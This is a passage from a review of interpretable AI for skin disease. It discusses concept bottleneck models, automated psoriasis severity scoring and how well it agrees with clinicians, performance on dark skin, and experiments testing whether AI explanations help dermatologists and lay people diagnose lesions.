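Even perfect labels may not contain enough information for a diagnosis. Wermelinger and colleagues trained a classifier on the 48 features alone to sort skin conditions into nine broad categories. Its AUC was 0.856, and using only shapes, colours or textures lowered performance considerably. A classifier that used a general-purpose model's description of the image had an AUC of 0.891. The small gap suggests that named features hold most of the information needed for these categories. However, 74% of the records belonged to one category, inflammatory disease, and people who wrote the descriptions may have known the diagnosis and mentioned the signs that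 fit it.

In *DermKG*, Huang, Li and Lin (2026) calculated a limit for more specific diagnoses. DermKG is a graph that links the 48 SkinCon features to 113 diseases. In the 3,230 images they used, dermatologists had marked about three features per image, and only 813 different combinations occurred. One of these, "plaque" with "erythema" (redness), described 11% of the images.

If ten images share a combination of features, and four show psoriasis, three eczema and three a fungal infection, a model that receives only the features must assign all ten the same diagnosis, so it can be right for at most four. Adding up these limits over all the combinations, Huang and colleagues found that no model could name the correct disease in more than 38.9% of the images, or the correct one of nine categories in more than 77.6%. Labelling every image "inflammatory" would give the correct category in 65.1%.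 The limits are optimistic because they assume that the most common diagnosis for every combination is available to the model in advance.

The limit applies to features recorded only as present or absent. A bottleneck model with values such as 0.6 or 0.8 could exceed it, either because the values reflect how pronounced a sign is or because they leak other information. A model that diagnosed far more than 38.9% of these diseases from the same 48 features would therefore need a test for leakage. Developers could also add features, but each one needs labels and gives the clinician another value to check.

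### The step from image to feature

In a bottleneck model, a clinician can follow the second step exactly, but the first is still a deep network. If that network gives "irregular streaks" a value of 0.9, the output doesn't show whether the value came from streaks, hairs or ruler marks. De Santis and colleagues call this a limitation of all concept bottleneck models. They know of no systematic way to tell whether a model has learned a feature as intended or through a spurious cue.

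Defenders of the design can argue that a feature is easier to check than a diagnosis, since a dermatologist can see whether a mole has streaks but needs a biopsy to confirm melanoma. If the feature's value is right, the reason behind it matters less for that patient. This argument holds for features that a person can judge reliably from the image. But checking the value doesn't reveal leakage, where the value looks right, and the same spurious cue may still produce a wrong value for the next patient.

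Some models show where each feature is in the image. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a bottleneck model that lets users check each concept against the region that activated it. In *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent features as maps instead of single values. Separate programs outline the lesion, the pigment network or the streaks, and a neural network makes a diagnosis from these outlines. The framework's AUC for separating melanomas from benign lesions was 0.775, close to the 0.784 of an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same 2,000 images.

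A dermatologist can compare an outline of streaks with the image more easily than a value of 0.9. But a convolutional network combines the maps, so the second step is no longer a sum that anyone can follow. Liu and colleagues can remove one map at a time to see how much the output changes, but this again tests the network from outside.

### PASI as a natural bottleneck

A severity model that reports PASI subscores has the form of a concept bottleneck model, because a deep network predicts the sixteen ratings and the PASI formula combines them into a total. Dermatologists chose the features long before anyone used deep learning to score psoriasis, and clinicians who record PASI already produce the labels.

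PASI is a better bottleneck than those used for diagnosis, for two reasons. First, the sixteen ratings determine PASI completely, because PASI is defined by them, whereas three features can't determine whether a red plaque is psoriasis or eczema. PASI therefore has no equivalent of the limit that Huang and colleagues calculated for diagnosis. Second, the PASI formula is public and fixed. The second step of an ordinary bottleneck model learns its weights and can learn to exploit hidden information in the feature values, but a fixed formula can't learn to do this.

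The subscores a clinician sees can still differ from those used in the calculation if the software rounds them for display. In the example with a total of 10.4, the trunk's redness was 3. If the model had computed 2.6 and the software displayed 3 but used 2.6 in the formula, the total would be 10.16, and a clinician who repeated the arithmetic with the displayed values would get 10.4. Developers can prevent this by rounding each subscore before the calculation or by displaying the exact value.

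How developers train the model matters more. If they train it only to match the total, the subscores don't have to be right. The trunk in the example had redness 3, thickness 2 and scaling 1, which add up to 6. A model that swapped redness and scaling would get the same sum and the same correct total of 10.4. A dermatologist who corrected the redness from 1 to 3 but overlooked the scaling would then make the total wrong by raising it to 11.6. To avoid this, developers have to train and test each subscore against its own ratings.

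A correction also changes only one value and doesn't remove the cause of the error. Suppose the warm lamp in the earlier example raised redness by one point in every region. If the dermatologist corrected only the trunk, the total would fall from 10.4 to 9.8, whereas correcting every region would bring it down to 8.5. A clinician who finds one subscore wrong because of the lighting should therefore check the same sign in the other regions.

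The step from photograph to subscore is as opaque as in any other bottleneck model. A subscore is also harder for a clinician to check than the presence of streaks, because choosing between a redness score of 2 and 3 is a matter of judgement. A dermatologist who disagrees with the model by one point may have found an error or may be a stricter rater.

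## Studies comparing automated severity scores with clinicians' scores

In agreement studies, clinicians score a group of patients, the model scores photographs of the same patients, and researchers calculate how closely the scores match. In some studies, a second clinician also scores the patients, which gives an idea of how much agreement is realistic. A one-point difference between the model and a clinician over redness means more if two dermatologists would rarely differ by that much.

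### Two measures of agreement

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the model's score and the clinician's, regardless of which is higher. If a clinician gives three patients PASI scores of 4, 10 and 20 and the model gives them 5, 8 and 23, the differences are 1, 2 and 3, and the MAE is 2.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares the disagreement between raters with the differences between patients. In a common form it is

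ICC = P / (P + R + E)

P is the variance between patients, which is large when some have mild disease and others severe. R is the variance between raters, which is large when one rater consistently scores higher than another. E is the remaining variance, for example from a rater who judges similar plaques differently on different days. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, but an ICC of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of the scores were right.

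Both measures depend on which patients take part. Suppose R is 1 and E is 4. If the patients vary widely and P is 25, the ICC is 25/30 = 0.83. If they all have fairly mild disease and P is 4, the ICC is 4/9 = 0.44, even though the raters are just as accurate. By contrast, the MAE tends to look better in mild disease. For Huang and colleagues' model, the MAE was 1.70 for patients with a PASI of up to 5, 1.48 for those between 6 and 10, and 3.29 for those above 10.

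### The first regional scorer and its missing grades

An early system came from Schaap, Cardozo and colleagues, who published *Image-based automated Psoriasis Area Severity Index scoring by Convolutional Neural Networks* in 2021. They used studio photographs of 326 children and young adults at a Dutch hospital, whose treating physicians had scored them in person shortly before. The researchers trained 12 networks, one for each of the four subscores on the trunk, arms and legs. They left out the head to keep the patients anonymous. Five physicians trained in PASI then scored the 109 sets of trunk photographs in the test set. The figures are ICCs:

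| Subscore (trunk) | Network and in-person score | Physicians using photographs and in-person score | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | 0.616 | 0.558 | 0.793 |
| Scaling | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.753 |
| Thickness | 0.580 | 0.573 | 0.769 |
| Area | 0.793 | 0.694 | 0.706 |

For redness, scaling and thickness, the five physicians who scored the photographs agreed with each other much better than with the colleague who had seen the patient. They tended to score too low, probably because they were all missing the same information. Agreement between people looking at the same photograph is therefore weak evidence that they are right about the patient. The in-person score came from one physician during a routine visit, and Schaap and colleagues acknowledge that it may also contain errors.

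The network did about as well as the physicians at scoring the three signs and better at scoring area. But it was trained to reproduce this clinic's in-person scores from the clinic's own photographs, and the physicians had no such training. The developers did not consider the network ready for clinical use.

Very few patients had the highest grades, so the developers removed these cases before training. As a result, the public version can give at most 3 for redness, thickness and scaling and at most 5 for area, according to its page on Grand Challenge, a website that hosts medical image software (*Automated PASI scoring*, 2021). A trunk with the maximum PASI ratings should contribute 21.6 points to the total, but the software can give it at most 0.3 × 9 × 5 = 13.5. A redness score of 3 may mean severe or very severe redness, and if treatment reduces the redness from 4 to 3, the score won't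 show the improvement.

Physicians can correct the subscores and read about the missing grades on the page. However, the developers left the fields headed "Mechanism", "Validation and Performance" and "Warnings" empty. A physician who relied on the page alone would know which scores to distrust in severe disease, but not how the software computes the others or how often they are right.

### PSO-Net and its two raters

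*PSO-Net* reports a study in which 344 patients were asked to photograph themselves at home on up to four occasions over eight weeks. Seven dermatologists at a contract research company scored the photographs, with each patient assigned to one of them. The paper treats these seven as "rater A". An eighth dermatologist, rater B, rescored the test set, which covered 170 occasions from 69 patients.

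| Comparison | ICC (95% confidence interval) | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| PSO-Net and rater A | 0.822 (0.77–0.87) | 1.68 |
| PSO-Net and rater B | 0.878 (0.84–0.91) | 1.43 |
| Rater A and rater B | 0.881 (0.84–0.91) | 1.41 |

(The paper's text gives the MAE for rater B as 1.59, but in its results table that figure belongs to a version with lower image resolution.)

PSO-Net therefore agreed with rater B about as well as the other dermatologists did. It agreed less well with rater A, even though its training scores came from the same seven people. This may be because the network learned something like the average of their scores, while each test score also reflects one person's habits.

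This is good evidence that the totals are as consistent as dermatologists' own, at least for patients like those in the study, which Johnson & Johnson sponsored. It is less useful for judging whether the patient who scored 10.4 belongs above the drug threshold of 10. The dermatologists differed from each other by 1.41 points on average, more than three times this patient's margin of 0.4, so a second dermatologist or PSO-Net could easily have scored the patient below the threshold.

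The paper also compares its MAE of 1.43 with 2.14 for Huang and colleagues' model and 1.02 for another system. Because these systems scored different patients, the comparison is only weak evidence of which one is more accurate.

### What a regression activation map shows

PSO-Net has its own kind of heat map, a regression activation map. "Regression" means that the output is a number on a scale instead of a class such as melanoma. PSO-Net has a separate network for each body region. The trunk network receives ten photographs, which the best version cuts into four pieces each, and turns every piece into 768 numbers. It gives each piece a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes the trunk's value from the weighted sum.

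To make the map, the software ranks the images by weight and selects one, usually near the top. It then uses gradients to find the areas of that image that influenced the trunk's value, much as Grad-CAM does for a diagnosis. The researchers inspected the maps by eye and concluded that they marked the plaques that contributed most. The highest weight in a set of images also tended to be larger when the regional score was higher. The network therefore gives particular images more weight when the disease is severe, but this doesn't establish what it responds to in them.

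Like other heat maps, this one cannot separate redness, thickness and scaling, because all three occur in the same plaques. If the trunk's value is 12, a map could at best show how many points come from each area, such as 7 from the left side and 5 from the right. The network may never compute how many points come from each sign, because its training compared only the trunk's value with the clinician's.

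Even dividing the score's points between places can be misleading, for the same reason that occlusion can miss one of two plaques. If two equal plaques together cover 28% of the trunk, hiding either one leaves 14%. Both percentages get the same area score, so even a perfectly accurate model would return the same value.

### Correct totals from wrong subscores

An agreement study that reports only totals cannot detect a model that swaps redness and scaling. Suppose a clinician rates the redness, thickness and scaling on a patient's trunk as 3, 2 and 1, and the model rates them as 1, 2 and 3. With an area score of 3, each set of ratings contributes 0.3 × 6 × 3 = 5.4 points to the PASI. The error in the total is zero, but the mean absolute error for the three signs is 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 4.

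Errors that cancel in one photograph may not cancel in the next. Suppose a warm lamp makes the model rate redness one point too high, and a flat photograph makes it rate thickness one point too low. The trunk's contribution is still 5.4. At the next visit the patient uses a neutral lamp, so only the thickness error remains. The contribution falls to 4.5, which looks like an improvement although the skin hasn't changed.

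Adding subscores can also raise the ICC, as Schaap and colleagues point out. Suppose each sign has a variance of 0.5 between patients and 0.5 from errors, which gives it an ICC of 0.50. If the three signs always rise and fall together but their errors are independent, the sum has a patient variance of 4.5 and an error variance of 1.5. Its ICC is 0.75, although the individual ratings are no more accurate.

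Huang and colleagues' results suggest that errors cancel out in practice. Given three photographs of each body part, their model predicted the exact area score in 71% of cases and the exact rating in 65% for redness, 65% for thickness and 58% for scaling. At these rates, five or six of a patient's sixteen ratings would be wrong on average, yet the MAE of the total was only 2.05. Cancelling may not fully explain this, because a wrong rating in a lightly affected region changes the total very little.

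Their comparison with 43 dermatologists is more telling. On a separate set of images, the dermatologists' totals were off by 4.67 points on average and the model's by 3.12. Seven of the dermatologists did better than the model. But the model was hardly better at the individual ratings:

| Exact ratings | Model | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Redness | 45% | 42% |
| Thickness | 42% | 44% |
| Scaling | 43% | 43% |
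| Area | 55% | 54% |

The model's error in the total score was a third smaller, even though it got about the same share of ratings right. Its wrong ratings must have been closer to the correct ones or offset each other more often.

Small errors in subscores can also add up. Zhu and colleagues report MAEs of 0.42 for redness, 0.45 for scaling and 0.48 for thickness, and argue that errors of less than half a grade are unlikely to change a patient's treatment category. This may be true for most patients, but if all three errors were in the same direction in every region, the score of the patient with a PASI of 10.4 would be about 2.6 points too high or too low. Their reference ratings also came mostly from a vision-language model, so the MAEs measure agreement with that model more than with clinicians.

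Another recent system rates the same three signs from 0 to 4 with YOLOv8, a convolutional network designed to detect objects. Practical Dermatology's *AI Model Accurately Scores Psoriasis Severity from Clinical Images* (2025) reports high accuracy but gives no agreement figures. The researchers used cross-validation, repeatedly training the model on most of the images and testing it on the rest. This shows whether the results are stable within the same image collections, but not whether the model works in another clinic.

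Models can be less accurate on images from a different hospital. *Vision-Language Models and Automated Grading of Atopic Dermatitis* (Lalonde and Ghodrati, 2025) describes an eczema model by Bang and colleagues that reached an average accuracy of 95% on close-up images from one hospital in Seoul but lost about 10% on images from another hospital. A model for nail psoriasis did better. *Advancement and independent validation of a deep learning-based tool for automated scoring* found that it remained accurate on 929 photographs from 118 new patients.

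### Tracking one plaque at home

For follow-up, a clinician mainly needs to know whether the disease has improved. Huang and colleagues tested how often their model ranked two visits correctly by severity. It was right for 96% of pairs 6 to 10 PASI points apart, but for only 73% of pairs within 5 points of each other, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In *AI-Powered Standardized Imaging for Objective Psoriasis Severity Assessment at home*, Oliver, Molnarova and colleagues followed one plaque on each of 26 patients, who received either guselkumab or a placebo for 16 weeks. The patients photographed the plaque every day with a colour calibration patch beside it. The software outlined the plaque, marked the red and scaly parts, and rated redness, scaling and thickness. The sum of its ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the physicians' scores.

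A correlation ignores constant differences, so software that always scored two points too low could still have a correlation of 1. The correlation also rose during the trial, from about 0.57 at the start to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the last weeks. This may be because the plaques came to vary more, rather than because the scoring improved. The trial had admitted only patients with a plaque rated from 6 to 9 out of 12, so the plaques were similar at first, and treatment then made them differ. The researchers also appear to have shuffled the photographs without keeping each patient's together, in which case the same plaque could have been in both the training and the test images.

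### Thickness in a flat photograph

Oliver and colleagues left thickness out of the marked image because they don't regard it as a visible surface feature, but the software still rates it. The software may use shadows, or it may infer thickness from redness and scaling. That inference would fail for a plaque that stays thick after the scale has gone.

Two eczema studies found that models had more difficulty rating raised skin than redness. *Educational Artificial Intelligence Software to Support Assessment of Atopic Dermatitis Severity* (Yamanaka, Pak and colleagues, 2026) is based on 3,676 smartphone photographs from 1,016 patients at 16 Japanese institutions. A panel of dermatologists agreed on a rating from 0 to 3 for each sign. The model's AUC for recognising ratings of 2 or more was 0.860 for redness, 0.850 for scratch marks, 0.834 for lichenification and 0.825 for raised or swollen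 skin. Lalonde and Ghodrati found a larger gap with GPT-4o, which gave the exact rating for redness in 72% of cases and for raised skin in only 49%, though they used a small set of images from a teaching guide.

Yamanaka and colleagues attribute the lower result to the loss of depth in a photograph. But the difference was small, and for ratings of 1 or more, raised skin had the highest AUC of the four signs. In Schaap and colleagues' study, physicians using photographs matched the in-person ratings slightly better for thickness (0.573) than for redness (0.558). Distorted colour in photographs may therefore affect ratings as much as the loss of depth does.

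Software with a good AUC can also give many wrong ratings. When Yamanaka and colleagues' software rated scratch marks at 2 or more, the panel agreed only 26% of the time, because such ratings were uncommon. The developers intend it for training clinicians, not for treatment decisions.

### Redness and area on dark skin

Dark skin affects more than the colour of inflammation, because the edge of a plaque may also stand out less. Stothers and colleagues (2025), in *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, studied how this affects the measurement of area. They used 754 photographs of psoriasis from six public collections. Their networks give each pixel a probability of being diseased, and the software outlines all pixels above a cut-off. The researchers compared the outlines with hand-drawn ones using the Dice score:

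Dice = 2 × shared area / (software's area + hand-drawn area)

A convolutional network called U-Net scored 0.682 on all images together and 0.475 on skin type VI, the darkest, when one cut-off was used for everyone. A lower cut-off for type VI raised its score on that group to 0.590. All three networks in the study needed a lower cut-off for type VI, so a shared cut-off tends to miss diseased skin in this group. If software outlines 20% of a trunk when psoriasis covers 30%, the area score falls from 3 to 2, and the trunk in the earlier example would contribute 3.6 points instead of 5.4.

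The evidence is limited, however, because only 16 of the images showed type VI skin, and about six of these were in the final test. With the common cut-off, one of the three networks, a transformer, even did slightly better on type VI (0.535) than on all images (0.510).

These figures are for area, and there is even less evidence about redness ratings. Only 14 of PSO-Net's 344 patients had skin type V or VI, so its test group probably included about three. If the model's error were five points larger for each patient with dark skin, the MAE for a group with the same proportion of these patients would rise by only 0.2 points. In Zhu and colleagues' collection, 6% of the images showed types V and VI.

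Including more patients with dark skin would help, but agreement with clinicians could still be misleading. If dermatologists underrate redness on dark skin, a model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same, and the better it learns this, the more closely its scores will agree with theirs.

### One number, subscores or outlines

Some systems return a single grade. In *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis*, Boostani, Gisondi and colleagues (2026) report 93.3% agreement between ChatGPT-5 and dermatologists on an overall severity grade from 1 to 4. The dermatologists and the chatbot graded the same photographs, and all the patients with psoriasis had skin type II or III. In *Deep Learning-Based Acne Severity Classification Using Standardized Facial Images of Japanese Patients*, Watanabe, Iinuma and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 349 facial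 images, each with one overall acne score. A clinician can check such a grade only by grading the patient again and comparing the two.

Other systems find the individual lesions first. A smartphone system by Huynh and colleagues, listed in Traini and colleagues' review, was trained on 41,859 marked acne lesions and derives its overall grade from the lesions it detects. In *Quantification of Efflorescences in Pustular Psoriasis Using Deep Learning*, Amruthalingam, Buerzle and colleagues used a model to colour the pustules and brown spots on a photograph and report their number and the percentage of skin they cover. They argue that a clinician can check the result at "a single glance".

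The ICCs in this study were 0.97 for the number of lesions and 0.93 for the area, but the model classified about 40% of the lesion pixels as healthy skin. The ICCs could still be high because some image sections contained many lesions and others almost none, and a model that misses part of every cluster still ranks the sections correctly. In a review of 100 sections, the model found 73% of the lesions and the experts found 84%. Most of the model's apparent false alarms were real lesions that the experts had overlooked.

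One photograph of a hand showed 118 pustules and 272 brown spots, and an expert needed 30 minutes to mark them all. With so many spots, a clinician can notice at a glance that a freckle has been marked as a brown spot, but probably not that a quarter of the spots are unmarked. Plaques are larger and fewer, so an unmarked one should be easier to see.

The systems differ in which parts of a score they make available for checking:

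| System | Outlines | Separate ratings | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PSO-Net* | No, only a heat map | No | PASI, with one value per region |
| Schaap and colleagues | No | Yes, without the highest grades | None for the head, so no full PASI |
| Huang and colleagues | No | Yes | PASI |
| Yamanaka and colleagues | No | Yes, but not area | No EASI |
| Oliver and colleagues | Yes | Yes, up to 3 | Score for one plaque |
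| Amruthalingam and colleagues | Yes | No | Number of lesions and percentage of skin |

In the trial described in *Mild psoriasis as a suitable model for proof‐of‐mechanism*, commercial software called PASIvision outlined the affected skin on full-body photographs and calculated ratings for the signs and a digital PASI. A dermatologist can use the outlines to see whether the software has missed a plaque or included a shadow, and can correct the area before looking at the ratings. The outlines show which skin a redness rating of 3 is supposed to describe, but not why the software gave that rating.

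## Experiments in which people diagnose with AI explanations

A clinician who receives outlines or subscores can compare them with the image, but may still accept a wrong answer. Testing whether an explanation helps people notice the mistake requires experiments with people, which are rarer than the explanations themselves. Allen and colleagues found 26 papers that used explanations in tools for skin cancer, 17 of which used image-based explanations such as heat maps. When Chanda and colleagues reported their first experiment, they knew of only one earlier large study that tested explanations for dermoscopic images with medical professionals, and its participants had mostly ignored the explanations. The user studies of ABELE and DermFM-Zero could not measure the effect of adding explanations.

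Higher accuracy does not prove that people are checking better. If a system is right more often than its users, they can improve simply by following it more. With two possible diagnoses,

Accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose 80% of a system's predictions are right, and users agree with 70% of its predictions whether they are right or wrong. The users are then right 62% of the time. If an explanation leads them to agree with 90% of predictions, again whether right or wrong, their accuracy rises to 74%, but they catch only 10% of the system's mistakes instead of 30%. If an explanation instead leads them to agree with only 30% of the wrong predictions and still 70% of the right ones, they catch 70% of the mistakes, but their accuracy rises only to 70%. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation helps users check the system therefore have to report what happens when the system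 is wrong.

### A system that names and locates features

For their 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. Fourteen dermatologists received 3,611 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles with their biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. For each image, they chose features from a fixed list, such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", and outlined them. A ResNet-50 then learned to predict these features. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, much as dermatologists do with a common checklist.

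Training minimised two errors at once:

Loss = feature error + 10 × (1 − D)

D is the Dice score for the overlap between the network's Grad-CAM map for a feature and the dermatologists' outline of it, averaged over all the features. The network therefore learned to produce heat maps that resemble what a dermatologist would draw. In the finished system, the average heat inside the lesion was 35.9 times the average outside it, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training rewarded this concentration of heat, so the ratio is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. The researchers checked faithfulness separately with a deletion test that scrambled the marked pixels, and concluded that the explanations remained faithful.

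The added features did not make the system less accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles it classifies correctly, was 81%, compared with 80% for the ordinary network.

Two dermatologists who advised on the display found that coloured heat maps hid the lesion and made them switch between two images, so the researchers drew a white polygon around the hottest region instead. Next to the polygon, clinicians saw the name of the feature and a note on whether the evidence for it was strong. The polygon leaves the lesion visible but doesn't show how the heat varies inside the outline.

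### More confidence but little more accuracy

The 116 participants were all dermatologists or dermatologists in training, except for one specialised nurse. Each diagnosed 15 images in three rounds at least two weeks apart. In the first round, they worked alone, chose features from the list and marked them on the image. In the second, they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third, they saw the diagnosis with its explanation. The images and their order stayed the same, but the participants weren't told this.

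| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with all predictions | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with wrong predictions | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1–10) | | 6.72 | 6.95 |

The system's diagnosis clearly helped. Adding the explanation changed accuracy by only 0.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 participants did better, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

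Agreement with the system rose significantly overall. Agreement with its wrong predictions rose by an average of 4.8 points, but this increase is uncertain because the confidence interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9. Since the system was right about 81% of the time, these figures imply that agreement with its correct predictions rose from roughly 80% to 82%. Participants seem to have followed the system a little more without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. However, those who agreed with a wrong prediction were not necessarily deferring to the system, since some lesions mislead both people and networks, and a participant may have reached the wrong diagnosis independently.

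The paper's headline figures are increases of 12.25% in confidence and 17.52% in trust. The average ratings, calculated from other figures in the paper, rose by only about 3.5% each. The larger numbers are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. If one trust rating rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average change is +25%, even though the average rating has not changed.

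The participants did not trust the system less when it reported weak evidence, so their added trust may not have gone to the right predictions. Their average trust was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none. They trusted it more when they agreed with its diagnosis (7.55) than when they disagreed (4.80), which suggests that they mostly judged the system by their own opinion of the lesion.

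The named features were also hard to check. When two clinicians explained their diagnoses of the same image, the features they chose overlapped by only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between a clinician and the system was 0.27. A clinician who would not have chosen "grey patterns" therefore had little reason to think the system was wrong, since a colleague might well have chosen different features too.

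For moles, the system's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had chosen this label for most of the moles in the training images. The label gives a clinician nothing specific to look for. When participants and the system agreed on melanoma, participants' trust was somewhat higher if they had chosen the same features as the system (a correlation of 0.23), but for moles the correlation was slightly negative.

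Experience also seemed to matter. Participants who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained more from the explanations than others. Those who rarely used a dermatoscope were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. The correlation between experience and benefit was weak, at 0.2, but it fits the idea that a list of technical features mainly helps people who already use those terms.

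### The eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and recorded their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 dermoscopic images, half of them melanomas. They saw the system's diagnosis in the first round and its explanation as well in the second, at least two weeks later, so the study had no round without AI.

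Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Each person diagnosed 16 images, so the gain amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Most of the dermatologists took part at their own computers, where a webcam tracked their eyes. Their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. The other 25 wore an eye-tracking device in a supervised session, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant (P = 0.31). This group was small and its gain was similar to the first group's, so the result is not evidence that the explanations failed there.

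The eye tracker counted fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one point. Dermatologists looked at the screen longer when they disagreed with the system's diagnosis. Without explanations, they averaged 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. When dermatologists agreed with the system, the explanations added about 2.5 fixations per image, or less than a second at an average of 0.31 seconds each.

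This could mean that the dermatologists checked the explanation or only that the screen had more on it. The researchers acknowledge that a fixation shows where someone looked but not why. They also separately analyzed cases in which the system was wrong and found no significant difference between the two rounds.

### Why the two results differ

The two results differ less than they appear to, although only the 2025 gain was statistically significant. Confidence intervals calculated from the reported P values are roughly 0.6 to 5.0 points for the 2025 gain and −1 to 3 points for the 2024 gain, so they overlap widely. Results like these would not be surprising if explanations raised accuracy by about two points in both settings.

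Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons for the larger gain in 2025. The dermatologists that year had only one task, whereas those in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and trust. The new system was also more accurate. It reached 86.5% on test images from the same sources as its training data, but only 76.9% on images from another clinic.

A third proposed reason is that the new display showed only the most confident explanation, while the earlier one also showed doubtful features and may have confused people. But according to the 2024 paper, the earlier display showed a doubtful feature only if the system had no strong evidence for any other. If so, the displays differed less than the later paper suggests.

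A change in the network's design matters more for interpretability. The 2024 network derived the diagnosis from the features by a fixed rule. The 2025 network outputs the diagnosis and the features separately, so that it could also learn from images without annotations, and the features no longer determine the diagnosis. It could recognise a melanoma from its colour and report "white lines" because they are also present. So the larger gain came from the system whose explanations were less firmly tied to its answers. An explanation can evidently improve dermatologists' diagnoses without faithfully describing how the network reached its own, perhaps by pointing out a feature they had missed.

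The greater accuracy may also come partly from dermatologists agreeing with the system more often. In the 753 cases with usable eye-tracking data, they agreed with it 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. Since the system was usually right, agreeing with it more often would raise accuracy even if dermatologists got no better at recognizing its mistakes.

Neither study can separate the effect of the explanation from that of doing another round, because the explanation always came last. The 2025 paper cites research showing that physicians rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, but that research concerned X-rays and similar images. Even without recognising an image, people can become more practised at the task or more used to the system. A group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition. The 2025 result is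 also based on only 48 images, compared with 196 in 2024, so a few lesions with unusually helpful explanations could have influenced it.

### Written explanations for lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of AI explanation on people with different levels of training. In their first experiment, 623 people without a medical background took a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, then each classified 12 clinical photographs as melanoma or mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

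Every participant received one of four kinds of assistance:

- the prediction with the model's confidence and nothing else;
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map;
- the prediction with three similar images that had the same diagnosis;
- the prediction with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a vision-language model.

A vision transformer made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V that diagnosis and the photograph, and prompted it for the reasons in a few bullet points. If the transformer had classified a mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V received "melanoma" as the diagnosis and generated reasons supporting it. As in *From Pixels to Explanations*, the text therefore contains no information about how the classifier reached its answer.

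AI assistance raised the participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the gain came from mistaking fewer moles for melanomas. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, an increase that could be due to chance. The assistance would therefore have spared people some unnecessary worry, but the results don't show that it would have helped them find more cancers.

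The size of the effect depended on the kind of assistance and on whether the AI was right. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation was best overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, the written explanation would stop helping once the system was right less than 61% of the time. Below about 58%, it would be worse than the prediction alone. At 50%, people would lose 3.9 points with written explanations and 3.0 with plain predictions.

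The evidence that the text made the difference is moderate. Compared with the plain prediction, neither the larger gain (P = 0.18) nor the larger loss (P = 0.11) was significant on its own, but the two together were (P = 0.03). Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so the figures for wrong advice come from about 300 decisions per method.

A version of the study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI news article about that version, quotes the lead author giving matching figures of about 13% and 21%. The more detailed results described here come from the preprint.

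The wrong explanations rarely contained made-up details. In one example, the transformer had misclassified an atypical mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this by pointing out that one half of the mole did not match the other. This was a reasonable description of an atypical mole, and asymmetry is on the standard list of warning signs. A layperson who checked the sentence against the photograph would have found it correct, but the explanation did not mention that many harmless moles are also asymmetrical.

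Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, lay people benefited more from poorly rated texts than from poorly rated heat maps or similar images, so the quality of the text did not seem to guide them. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Wrong advice with a written explanation also made people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy.

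Lutton (2026) describes a randomised study in which people tried to name skin conditions from photographs. Those given AI predictions were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those using ordinary methods such as a web search. The predictions also raised people's confidence, but did not improve their understanding of what kind of care to seek.

### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from hundreds of diseases. Most of the images showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. Working alone, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases and included it among their three in 16.1%. AI assistance raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

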